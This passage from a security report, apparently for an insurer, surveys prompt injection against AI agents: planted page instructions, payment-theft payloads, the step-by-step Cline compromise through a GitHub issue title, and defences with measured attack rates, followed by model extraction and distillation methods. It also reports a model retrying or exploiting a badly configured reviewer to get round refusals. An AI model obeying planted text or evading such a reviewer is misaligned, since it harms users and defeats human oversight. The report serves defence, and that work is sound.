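Some instructions have several purposes, so the rows add up to more than the total. Most of the disruptive ones are meant to produce nonsense, such as a string of random numbers, but 157 contain commands that would do damage if an agent ran them, for example by deleting a database. Thirteen instructions, fewer than one in a thousand, are meant to steal data, and nine of those target only the system prompt.

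These counts don't show how many attacks happen each year, because a monthly scan mostly counts the same injections again. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive, and 66 per cent of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection.

### Do models obey what is on these pages?

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow such instructions. They took 100 different instructions from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent.

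The page's format made a large difference to how often the models obeyed the injected instructions. They obeyed in 3.9 per cent of runs when the page was stripped down to plain text, and the three smallest models did so in 8 per cent. Rates were lower for formats that kept the page's structure, probably because the structure showed that the text was in a hidden element. Errors also account for some of the reduction. About a quarter of the runs with the full server response failed, mainly because the input was too long for the model, and a failed run produced no summary in which the model could obey. The two commercial closed models followed five instructions in 800 runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

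The models in this test had no tools, so following an injected instruction meant only changing their output, for example by switching to German. The test measured how often models followed instructions that people happened to have planted, most of which were crude. Attackers who tailor their text to one product, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak, will probably succeed more often.

As a rough estimate from the two results, a company's assistant that reads 100,000 randomly chosen web pages a year should encounter a planted instruction on about 0.8 of them. At the plain-text rate of 3.9 per cent, it would obey one roughly every 30 years, and that instruction would most likely be to do something nonsensical.

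Real assistants do not read pages at random, however, and planted instructions are concentrated on certain sites. One instruction, a request for a story, appears on 1,463 pages across only two hosts. Job listings and shopping sites have higher rates than banking and air travel sites, so a recruiter's assistant is more exposed than a bank's. The count is a lower bound because it omits instructions in images, most instructions in languages other than English, and any that a site shows only to AI visitors. But about half of the collected instructions are in response headers, which software normally discards when it extracts a page's text.

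Khodayari and colleagues agree with Google that most planted instructions are crude and very few try to steal data. However, they class demands for nonsense and self-promotion as offensive, while Google separates pranks and promotion from malice. If only damaging commands and data theft count as malicious, as Google's labels suggest, the total is about 170 of the 15,387 instructions, or 1 per cent. If Google's malicious category was similarly small, its 32 per cent rise would amount to a few dozen more instructions. Khodayari and colleagues take that rise as a sign that injections may have become more common since they collected their data. They also note that neither Google nor Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from the security firm Palo Alto Networks on injections in its internet traffic data, estimates how common injections are.

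### Attempts aimed at money

Some planted text is plainly criminal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten examples that the security firm Forcepoint found on public websites. One gives an agent a PayPal link and complete instructions for paying $5,000. Another tries to make a programming assistant delete files. Forcepoint researcher Sewani argues that such exact payment details show the attack was meant for immediate use. The details do show intent, but Forcepoint names no one who paid. Forcepoint also found the same templates on several domains, and Help Net Security quotes the firm as calling this a sign of "organized tooling". However, neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

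In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the security firm Zscaler describes a website that pretends to offer a Python library. Human visitors see a request to pay for a developer key. Hidden text gives AI agents step-by-step instructions to pay the fee themselves, in a small sum of cryptocurrency (0.0012 ether). Zscaler found some payments in the attacker's wallet but none for that amount, so it has no evidence that the site had fooled an agent.

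Zscaler then ran an agent with a browser and a payment tool on 26 different models in a closed test environment. Four of them paid, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. This makes the threat credible for a company whose agents can spend money, but the test's 15 per cent success rate cannot be applied to real attacks, because nobody knows how many agents able to make payments visited the site. Banker, a research director at Zscaler, suspects that the attacker chose sums of one to five dollars to stay below fraud alerts and agents' spending limits. If he is right, victims may not notice a loss, and companies would be unlikely to report one.

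Attackers also use prompt injection to protect other attacks. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that a hacking group put an injection into a malicious script to disrupt AI-assisted analysis of its code. The mention of nuclear weapons was presumably meant to make the model refuse to continue. If this worked, defenders relying on the AI tool could fail to recognise the malware.

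### Criminal interest in the technique

The security firm Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools) rose by 67 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). That figure combines all three subjects, and AI agents and the protocol have many uses apart from prompt injection. All AI-related discussion on the forums grew by 45 per cent over the same period, so the three subjects' share of it rose by only about 15 per cent. Jailbreaking was still the most popular topic.

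MONST3R-AI, the tool Bitsight describes in most detail, does not rely on prompt injection. Its buyers paste in stolen keys for AI services, and an agent scans other people's systems for weaknesses at the key owner's expense. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were also developing tools for indirect injection. Developing a tool shows intent and some capability, which NIST's method takes into account, but it does not show that anyone has used the tool successfully.

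Counts of malicious add-ons for agents are also hard to interpret. ESET, another security firm, examined 900,000 "skills", small components that extend what an agent can do. The number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026). Some of these skills override the user's instructions, which is prompt injection. Others download ordinary malware or steal passwords, and ESET's total combines them with the prompt injections.

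### The Cline compromise

The best-documented case of harm began with a bug report. Cline is an open-source programming assistant with millions of users. In December 2025 its maintainers set up an agent, running Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports that people file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file one, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how an outsider could get from there to Cline's release system:

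1. The attacker files a report whose title tells the agent to install a software package. The package contains the attacker's code, which runs during installation.
2. The code fills a storage area that Cline's automated jobs share, until GitHub deletes the legitimate files in it. It then puts tampered files in their place.
3. At night, the job that builds test releases loads the tampered files. This job holds the credentials for publishing Cline, and the attacker's code steals them.
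4. The attacker publishes a version of Cline under its maker's name.

Khan, a security researcher, tested the attack on a copy of the project, and Claude followed the instructions in the planted title every time. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and sent several later messages, but got no answer. He published the flaw on 9 February. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, the company removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one for npm, a public registry of software packages. On 17 February someone used the npm credential that was still active to publish a tampered version of Cline's command-line tool.

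For about eight hours, anyone who installed this version also got OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent they had not asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays the grith.ai blog's estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines may be lower, because one machine can download a package more than once. Rizwan reports that nobody accessed user data and that Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. Cline had to audit two months of releases and replace its credentials, but Rizwan does not say how much this cost.

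The tampered package alone does not prove that the intruder got in through prompt injection. Khan had noticed signs of tampering in failed nightly builds around the start of February but could not tell how the intruder had entered. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, then recovered a deleted bug report from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had filed it on 28 January with an injection in the title, copied from a test project that Khan had left public. The account closed the report about five minutes later and renamed it "user error". The intruder's code is gone, so the link between this report and the stolen credential is inferred from the timing and the matching technique. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter proving a point, since the package contained no malware and the same account had probed another company's test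 project the day before.

Injection was therefore very probably the first step in the attack, and it let a stranger run commands inside Cline's systems. The later steps relied on conventional security failures. Cline could have prevented the tampered release by not letting the agent run commands, by keeping the release job off shared storage, or by deleting the right credential. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw builds on PromptPwnd, a weakness researchers had already described in other projects' automated jobs.

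The loss was small largely because the intruder chose a harmless payload. The same access could have delivered malware to every developer who updated Cline. A company could have been a victim without running an agent if one of its programmers installed the package that morning. Other confirmed harm from prompt injection has been even smaller. In 2023, for example, it led some Chevrolet dealers to switch off their chatbots.

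### A supplier that instructed its customers' agents

In December 2026 a developer found that Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud provider, was sending instructions to the AI agent he used to manage his account. After about an hour of normal use, the provider's official command-line tool began to return errors. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), some of these contained a long English text addressed to the agent, with requests for the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the location of his code, and the agent's task and operating instructions. His queries required none of this information.

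Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text. It said that frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered a control against automated abuse, and that it would use the details only for security. It promised to stop returning such countermeasures as prompts, and to use them only with conclusive evidence of malicious use. This explanation is incomplete, because the developer later got the same text in reply to a single request, although his account may have been flagged for his earlier heavy use. Another forum user could not reproduce the response.

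The developer supplied none of the information, and no evidence has emerged that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. The case therefore counts as an attempt against live systems, with no confirmed loss. Alibaba Cloud's stated motive resembles that of the websites in Khodayari and colleagues' collection that plant text to detect AI visitors, but Alibaba Cloud also asked for private details.

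A filter that trusts known senders would have let this text through, since it came from the provider's own servers with a valid security certificate. The insurer's assistant reads the output of suppliers' tools in the same way, so the insurer's risk register should list suppliers among those who can place text in the assistant's context window.

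## Which controls reduce prompt injection, and by how much?

Training, marking untrusted text and filtering make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, and developers publish detailed figures on them. Permissions, approval steps and application design limit the harm when the model does follow one. Far fewer measurements exist for these controls, but the case for them depends less on measurement because, for example, an assistant without access to a file can't leak it.

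### How testers measure resistance

An attack success rate depends heavily on the attacker. In a fixed test, every model faces the same list of prepared attacks. Other testers can repeat it easily, but a model may have learned to resist the attacks on the list without getting better at resisting anything new. In an adaptive test, the attacker watches how the model responds and rewrites the attack. Anthropic warns in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that fixed tests can give "a false sense of security". (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.)

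The number of attempts also matters, as it does when an assistant reads the same document many times. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. A 1 per cent rate is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports it as Anthropic's result against an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques, and describes it as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

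Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. It overstates the chance when some situations are harder to attack than others. Suppose an attempt succeeds 2 per cent of the time in half of all situations and never in the other half. The average is still 1 per cent, but after 100 attempts in each situation, the attacker has succeeded in only 43 per cent of them. The formula also overstates the chance if the company notices and blocks the attacker after ten attempts, but understates it if the attacker learns from each failure.

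Published attack success rates tend to be lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on this older model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, about 38 per cent would have succeeded within ten and 99 per cent within a hundred. Retries therefore helped the attacker nearly as much as the formula predicts up to ten attempts, but much less after that.

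### What the newest system cards report

The figures for Claude Opus 5 below are for the model with extended thinking, in which it writes out its reasoning before it acts. A scenario is one test situation, and it counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeds.

| Model and test | Attempts | Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, 1,130 fixed Gray Swan attacks | 1 | Off | 0.2% |
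| Claude Opus 5, 1,130 fixed Gray Swan attacks | 15 | Off | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive, writing code | 200 per scenario | Off | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive, writing code | 200 per scenario | On | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive, operating a computer | 200 per scenario | Off | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive, operating a computer | 200 per scenario | On | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
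| Claude Opus 5, adaptive, using a browser | 10 per scenario | Off | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive, using a browser | 10 per scenario | On | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1,810 fixed Gray Swan attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect attacks by OpenAI's own attacker | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 5 and did about as well or better on every prompt injection test reported in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

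Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models on different sets of attacks, so the table doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 is four times as hard to attack as GPT-6 Astra. Both developers used attacks that Gray Swan had collected in public competitions, but OpenAI's set is larger and includes attacks from later rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, was tested on both sets. Attackers beat it within 15 attempts 20.0 per cent of the time on Anthropic's set and 27.0 per cent on OpenAI's. Anthropic's chart also includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini's score with the others because contestants had attacked that model when they created the set.

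Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 variants, and 2.94 per cent against Luna, another variant (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*). On Anthropic's Gray Swan set, the success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0 per cent against Sol and 43.9 per cent against Luna. A company that relied on OpenAI's test to choose Luna for its resistance could have made the wrong choice.

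A zero attack success rate may not hold in later tests. VentureBeat, reporting on the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, said that all 200 attack attempts in a coding test failed, even with no safeguards in place. In the Opus 5 card, attacks on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7 per cent of attempts on coding tasks. The two figures don't show whether the newer model was more vulnerable, the scenarios had changed or the attacker had improved.

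Attack success rates also vary widely between scenarios. In the computer test, about 15 of 2,800 attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 1 attempt in 13 worked. The average of 0.54 per cent is therefore much too low for a company whose assistant resembles that scenario. This is a good reason to test one's own application instead of copying a rate from a system card.

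Even a well-chosen attack success rate is not the yearly likelihood of a successful attack. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its assistant, and every failed attempt may give them away. But a single injected prompt on a public page can reach every assistant that reads the page.

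### Training the model

Developers train models to resist injection by attacking them during training. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, a model that writes attacks. When an attack works, the target model learns from the failure, and GPT-Red then has to find a new attack. The target must also keep completing legitimate tasks, so that it doesn't learn to ignore every instruction it reads in a document. For example, if a handler asks the insurer's assistant to follow the garage's directions for booking an inspection, the assistant should follow them.

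From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate of GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. For the Gray Swan attacks, which people outside OpenAI had found, the success rate within 15 attempts fell by a factor of about three, from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. But a model trained against one attacker will probably resist that attacker best, so I expect an outside test to be closer to the attacks a company will face.

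Larger or more expensive models are not always more resistant to prompt injection. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7 per cent of the time against Claude Mythos 5, but 0.93 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. The kind of task matters too, since attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45 per cent of the time in the coding test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, also reports large gains in resistance for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model designed for quick, repetitive work.

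A new model can also be weaker in one respect while it improves in others. *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 is better than before at resisting instructions in web pages and tool results, but worse at resisting instructions in text that staff paste into the chat. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, covers pasted text. This weakness is a problem for the insurer because a handler who copies a paragraph from a repair estimate into the chat presents the fraudster's words as the handler's own, with little to show the model that they are untrustworthy. The insurer should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes models, for every route by which outside text comes in.

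### Marking untrusted text

An application can tell the model which parts of the context window come from outsiders. The simplest way is to put a marker before and after each document and state in the system prompt that everything between the markers is material to read and never an instruction. An attacker who knows the closing marker can write it into the document so that the text after it appears to come from the application. The application can prevent this by choosing a new random marker for each request. It can also mark outside text throughout, for example by replacing every space with an unusual character.

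Microsoft uses one such technique, called spotlighting, alongside filters and hardened system prompts, according to PYMNTS. Khodayari and colleagues' comparison of page formats gives marking some indirect support. Marking costs almost nothing, so it is worth doing even though models sometimes ignore the markers.

### Filters on what comes in and what goes out

An input filter inspects text before the model acts on it. Anthropic's input filters, called probes, check tool results for text that resembles an injected instruction. An output filter inspects what the model is about to do. Anthropic's auto mode setting combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

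The effect of the probes alone varies widely. In the coding test, they cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 by 70 per cent with extended thinking and 76 per cent without it. They cut successful attacks on Mythos 5 by only 9 per cent, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11, which may be chance. In the computer test, they cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 with extended thinking by 28 per cent.

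Both filters together did much better in the browser test. Without safeguards, 31.5 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, or about 400 out of 1,290. With auto mode, one attempt succeeded. The older model with filters was therefore much safer than Opus 5 without them, against which 3.70 per cent of attempts succeeded. This is encouraging for a company that can't change its model soon.

With auto mode, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of the situations a company's assistant will face, which they are not, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3 per cent of situations, at 95 per cent confidence. Anthropic says the attackers refined their text against the model, but does not say whether they could also practise against auto mode. The filters are also part of Anthropic's products, so an insurer that builds its own assistant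 on the API should ask which of them it gets.

Filters also block some harmless text, which attack success rates don't measure. Suppose the insurer receives 100,000 documents a year and 500 contain hidden instructions. A filter that catches 70 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless documents would raise 350 correct alarms and 995 false ones. Staff may soon stop reading the alarms if about three in four are false. Anthropic doesn't report a false-alarm rate with its attack results, so the insurer would have to measure it on its own documents.

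An output filter also has to work when the model retries a blocked action. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, a second model reviews risky commands and can refuse them. OpenAI tested how models respond to a refusal, with no attacker involved. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3 per cent it exploited gaps in a badly configured review. GPT-6 Astra did not try to get round the refusal in any run.

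### What adaptive attacks did to these defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences tested. Anthropic cites the paper as its reason for not relying on fixed tests.

Developers have since changed both their tests and their products. Anthropic has retired an older benchmark because its models scored close to the maximum, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own for the same reason. Both now use automated attackers that improve with practice, and both publish results for repeated attempts. Anthropic also uses separate filters on incoming text and outgoing actions, so an attacker has to get past these as well as the model. These changes probably explain part of the fall in success rates during 2026. But the developers run most of the tests themselves, and Anthropic was still setting up the public contest in which outsiders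 could attack Opus 5 for a reward.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task requires. For the insurer's assistant, that is access to the claim the handler is working on. The software that fetches the files has to enforce this limit, because an injection can override a rule that exists only in the system prompt.

Least privilege limits the loss from a successful prompt injection. No published success rate measures this benefit, because the model is still as easy to manipulate. In the earlier invented example of two leaks a year, a model that was ten times as resistant would leak once every five years, if attackers did not change their methods. With least privilege, there might still be two leaks a year, but each would expose one claim instead of the whole archive. This is less convenient for handlers, who would have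 to use another tool to check whether the same garage appears in other claims.

Blocking outgoing channels removes one of the three conditions for data theft, but EchoLeak showed that this works only if the company also checks the destinations it has approved. At the insurer, a list of approved recipients alone would not stop the fraudster, who is a claimant and therefore legitimately on it. The software has to check the content as well as the recipient, so that a claimant's address receives only documents from that claimant's own claim.

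Human approval requires a person to approve a model's action before it takes effect. The closest measurement comes from OpenAI, which tested models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but did not specifically test planted attacks. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to stop and ask the user, the share of runs with a harmful outcome fell from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. For GPT-6 Astra, which made fewer mistakes to begin with, the share of harmful runs fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent, and data disclosure did not fall.

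In OpenAI's test, the model decided when to ask for approval, and an injection that controls the model might also stop it from asking. The insurer should therefore have its mail software hold each message until a handler releases it. The handler needs to see the real recipient and attachments, because a summary by a manipulated model may be false. Approval also works only while people keep it on and pay attention. Constantin reports that Manifold Security rated the fake-click flaw in Claude for Chrome high in severity, but critical where the user had switched on "Act without asking". A handler who approves 200 harmless emails a day is likely to approve the next one without reading it, so it makes sense to reserve approval for payments and messages that contain customer data.

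### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

The most thorough approach is to build the application so that text from outsiders never reaches the model that decides what to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a design of this kind. Suppose a handler asks the insurer's assistant to email the garage and confirm the total on its estimate. Under such a design, the assistant would work as follows:

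1. A planning model reads the handler's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: open the estimate, extract the total and the garage's address, and send a confirmation.
2. Ordinary software runs this program. When it needs something from the estimate, it passes the document to another model that has no tools.
3. The reading model returns only what the program asked for, here a sum and an email address. The planning model never sees the document or these values, so a hidden instruction to send out customer files can't add a step to the program.
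4. The software labels each value with its origin and with who may see it. Anything computed from a value inherits its labels.
5. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with rules that the insurer has written. One rule might forbid sending any customer's file to an address that came from an attachment. If a call breaks a rule, the software stops it or asks the handler.

The hidden instruction can still corrupt a value. The model that reads the estimate might return a false total or the fraudster's address, and the rules then have to block any harmful action that follows. They can't check whether an amount is fair or a summary is true, so the design protects against unauthorised actions much better than against deception. But its protection doesn't depend on how often a model resists an attack, because the program's steps are fixed before the estimate is read and the rules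 give the same result however many times an attack is repeated.

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where information comes from and where it may go. PYMNTS describes FIDES's protection against indirect injection as deterministic, meaning it relies on fixed rules rather than a model's prediction.

Such designs make the assistant less useful. If a handler asks the assistant to do whatever the solicitor's letter requests, the planning model can't write the program, because the steps depend on a letter it must not read. The insurer would have to refuse such tasks, hand them to a person or relax the separation. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Rules that are too strict block legitimate work or produce so many requests for approval that staff stop reading them.

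### Can anyone solve the problem, or only contain it?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, a doubt the NCSC's David C shares. The article gives a more hopeful view of browser agents because of the result with auto mode. Anthropic claims less than the article does. It reports that no attack succeeded in its test, and still lists prevention among its highest priorities.

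Part of this disagreement is about the word "solved". For some tasks, a good model with filters may already come close to solving prompt injection, if that means attacks fail often enough for most companies to accept the remaining risk. The evidence doesn't support the stricter claim that no text can manipulate the model, since some attacks still succeed against even the best models without filters, and a test can't show that the next attacker will fail. David C's argument is also about the model, so a design that contains the problem by keeping untrusted text from controlling decisions doesn't refute it.

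The controls the insurer needs depend on how much a successful attack could cost. For an assistant that drafts summaries which staff check against the documents, it could reasonably rely on a resistant model and filters. But if an assistant can pay claims or open every customer's file, the insurer should choose permissions and approvals on the assumption that an attack will eventually work, because a fraudster can try again with another claim and one success could be very expensive.

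| Control | What it changes | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Chance that the model follows planted text | Success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra | Changing models and repeating tests; possible new weaknesses |
| Marking untrusted text | Chance that the model follows planted text | Indirect: models obeyed less often when pages kept their structure | Very little |
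| Input filter | Chance that planted text takes effect | Cut successful attacks by 9% to 76% in Anthropic's coding test, depending on the model and setting | False alarms; an extra check on each document |
| Input and output filters together | Chance that a harmful action goes through | Success against Opus 4.8 in a browser fell from 31.5% to 0.08% | False alarms; blocked legitimate actions |
| Least privilege | Size of the loss | Follows from the access rules; no measured rate | A less convenient assistant; work on permissions |
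| Blocked outgoing channels | Chance that data leaves | EchoLeak shows that one approved service can undo the block | Fewer links, images and automatic messages |
| Human approval | Chance that an action takes effect | Harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test not specific to injection | Staff time; careless approvals |
| Separate planning and reading | Which actions planted text can trigger | Follows from fixed rules, if they are correct | Some tasks become impossible; rules need upkeep |

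## How can a model be copied from its answers, who does it, and what hinders them?

An outsider who can only query a model may try to recover its exact weights, train another model to imitate it, or learn a secret about its design. Researchers have used queries to recover every weight of some small models, but only a small part of the weights of large ones. Training an imitation doesn't require the weights, and American developers accused several Chinese laboratories of doing this in 2026. A design secret, such as the size of a model's layers, may save a competitor some experiments, though it isn't a product in itself.

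An intruder who downloads the weights file from a server gets an exact copy of the model without sending any queries. Encryption, access rules and staff checks protect the file, but they don't stop a customer who pays for access from keeping the answers.

### Solving a small model exactly

Many models that companies run are far smaller than a language model. To flag suspicious claims, the insurer might use a logistic model, which multiplies each of a few inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability p. Anyone who sees p can undo the conversion, because log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the weighted inputs.

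Each answer therefore gives the attacker one linear equation. A model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are enough, as long as each adds information that the others don't contain. Suppose the insurer's model has two inputs, the size of the claim in thousands of pounds and the number of earlier claims, and an attacker sends three queries:

| Claim size (£000) | Earlier claims | Model's answer, p | log(p/(1 − p)) |
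|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1824 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3775 | −0.5 |

Raising the claim by £1,000 adds 0.5 to the last column, so the weight on claim size is 0.5. One earlier claim adds 1.0, so the weight on earlier claims is 1.0. Putting these weights into the equation for the £1,000 claim with no earlier claims gives −1.5 = 0.5 + b, so b is −2, and the attacker now has the whole model. If the insurer inspects claims that score above 50 per cent, a fraudster with no earlier claims can work out that it won't inspect a claim of up to £4,000.

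*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) introduced this equation-solving attack and another for decision trees, and demonstrated extraction on the machine-learning services of BigML and Amazon. In the paper's experiments, the attack on logistic models took 41 queries on average and produced error-free copies, according to *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017). Real conditions differ, the 2017 paper cautions, partly because companies may retune a model daily, which makes a copy outdated. A company that publishes exact scores from a simple model still has this weakness, because the algebra has not changed.

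Rounding the scores helps only a little. If the insurer showed whole percentages, a copy made from the attacker's three queries would score a £4,000 claim with one earlier claim at 75 per cent instead of 73, and further queries would reduce the error. Showing only the decision, "inspect" or "pay", is more effective because the attacker then has no number to put into the equation. The attacker can still train a new model on many such decisions, an attack the 2016 paper calls less effective but potentially harmful.

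### What a language model's scores reveal

A language model's last step also consists of multiplication and addition. The earlier layers turn the text in the context window into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The model then multiplies this list by a large matrix to get a score for every token it could write next. A model may have tens of thousands of tokens to score but only a few thousand numbers in its hidden state, so the scores can't all vary independently.

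A toy model shows how this exposes the length of the hidden state, which researchers call the hidden dimension. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of three tokens and its hidden state has two numbers. The first token's score is the first number, the second token's score is the second number, and the third token's score is their sum. An attacker who doesn't know this collects many lists of three scores. Once the attacker has two lists that aren't multiples of each other, every further list is a weighted sum of those two, so the attacker can infer that the hidden dimension is two.

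In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this with commercial models. They stacked the score lists from many queries into a table and computed its rank, the number of lists that are not combinations of the others. The rank rises with each new answer and stops at the hidden dimension. The same calculation, a singular value decomposition, also yields the last layer's matrix, but not uniquely. Multiplying that matrix by an invertible matrix and the hidden states by its inverse leaves every score unchanged, so the scores alone can't show which version the developer uses. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how to narrow this uncertainty to a rotation or reflection by using the way models rescale their hidden states.

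Carlini and colleagues recovered the last-layer matrices of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The models have hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also found the exact hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its full last-layer matrix would cost less than $2,000. They did not recover the earlier layers, which perform nearly all the computation, so nobody could use the result to run a copy.

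The attack needs token scores, but the API doesn't have to show them all. If customers can raise the scores of tokens they choose, an attacker can work out the hidden scores from the few highest, or even from the top token alone, though this takes more queries. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder after the researchers reported it. The 2026 paper goes one layer deeper but recovers a measure of that layer's width, not its weights. Exact recovery is therefore a small risk for a large language model, and imitation is the main concern for a company worried about copying.

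### How distillation works

In distillation, the copied model is called the teacher and the new one the student. A competitor would go through these steps:

1. It chooses the abilities it wants, such as writing program code, and prepares prompts that call for them, often by varying a few templates.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, with as much of the teacher's reasoning as it can get.
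3. It discards bad answers. It can run code against tests, and have another model grade prose.
4. It trains the student on the remaining pairs of prompt and answer. For each token in a saved answer, training adjusts the student's weights so that this token becomes more probable.
5. It tests the student, finds its weak points and collects more answers there.

The student model can learn only from what appears in the teacher model's answers. Tone and format appear in nearly every answer, so they are easy to copy. A rare fact appears only if a prompt happens to elicit it, and a small student may lack the capacity to store everything a large teacher has learned.

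Difficult reasoning is hard to learn from final answers alone. If the teacher answers a long settlement calculation with "£4,310", the student gets the right number but not the method. A distiller therefore wants the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Long tasks are also hard to learn from the teacher's successes, which contain few examples of how to recover from the mistakes the student makes. Reinforcement learning can help, because the student attempts tasks itself and the teacher can grade the attempts.

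The student often lacks the teacher's safeguards, because a distiller has no reason to collect refusals and filters that run outside the teacher can't be copied from its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that a student can also gain dangerous abilities, for example in biology, even when the collected answers contain little on the subject, because better general reasoning helps in every subject. Anthropic bases this on its own experiments but gives no figures from them.

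### The accusations of 2026

In early 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released a powerful and apparently cheap model. OpenAI then said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models, according to Liu's *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (2026). OpenAI went further in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes firms that once only collected chains of thought but now also generate new training data, clean it on a large scale and apply a form of reinforcement learning. Lawfare, a website on law and security, noted that Google had reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model.

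Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. Its September report covers later campaigns and more laboratories.

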